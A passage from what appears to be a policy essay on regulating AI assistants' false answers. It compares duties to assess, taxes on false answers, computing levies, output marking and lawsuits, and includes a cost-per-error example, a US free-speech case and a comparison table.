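### What a duty to assess can do without a price

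A regulator can often tell which precautions are worthwhile before anyone has put a dollar value on the harm. Suppose an assessment finds that an assistant gets 4 percent of health questions wrong in English and 12 percent wrong in Maltese. The regulator can ask why the company hasn't improved the Maltese answers without knowing how much harm each wrong answer does. Suppose also that the company could prevent a million false answers a year by adding a drug database for $500,000, or prevent 100,000 by rewriting its warnings for $200,000. The database costs 50 cents for each false answer it prevents and the warnings cost $2, so the company should start with the database. It needs an estimate of the harm only to decide when further precautions are no longer worth the money.

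A duty to assess also produces the figures that every other tool depends on. A company may prefer not to test its own answers because the results could help a plaintiff, but a legal duty would require it to. The company would still have a reason to write the assessment as vaguely as possible, and it pays the auditors. The assessments would be more useful if regulators specified the sample, subjects and languages, and had independent graders check the answers.

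In the United States, a duty to report on misinformation might not survive a court challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled the companies to speak about controversial subjects. A duty to publish how often an AI system gets drug doses and polling dates wrong would be easier to defend.

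### How these tools compare with lawsuits

| Tool | Proof of causation | Exposure to free-speech challenge | Information required | Small and open-weight developers | Risk of political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Needed, though a state may be able to prove it for a whole population | High for disputed claims, low for false advertising | The harm, its cause and each company's share | Reaches those whose output investigators can trace and who can pay | An attorney general can choose targets for political reasons |
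| Tax on false answers | Needed to set the rate by harm, but not to collect the tax | High | Error rates and the harm per error | Poor, because nobody can sample answers on private computers | High, because officials decide what is false |
| Flat levy | Not needed | Moderate if only a few companies pay | Revenue, answers or computing time | Good if the levy falls on rented computing | Moderate, because officials may choose who gets the money |
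| Duty to assess | Not needed, but the company must consider likely effects | Lower in Europe than in the US | The company's logs | Poor under the Digital Services Act, which reserves this duty for very large services | Moderate, because regulators can press companies about lawful opinions |
| Duty to mark AI output | Not needed | Fairly low | A mark that survives editing | Good on paper, but users of open-weight models can remove the marks | Low |

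A duty to assess is the most practical first step for the largest assistants. It requires no proof that any answer harmed anyone, and it would replace some of the guesses in the tax calculation with data. Until that data exists, a tax on false answers makes little sense, because the rate could be wrong by a factor of several hundred and might do more harm than the false answers. Of these tools, only lawsuits can make a company pay for harm it has already done.

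Open-weight models are the hardest to tax, because there may be no company that can count their answers. A levy on computing could cover some of their use. Someone who generates a million articles with an open-weight model usually has to rent computers, and the rental company could collect the levy without knowing what the model wrote. But a hospital using the same model to translate leaflets would pay the same rate, and anyone who owns the necessary computers would avoid the levy.
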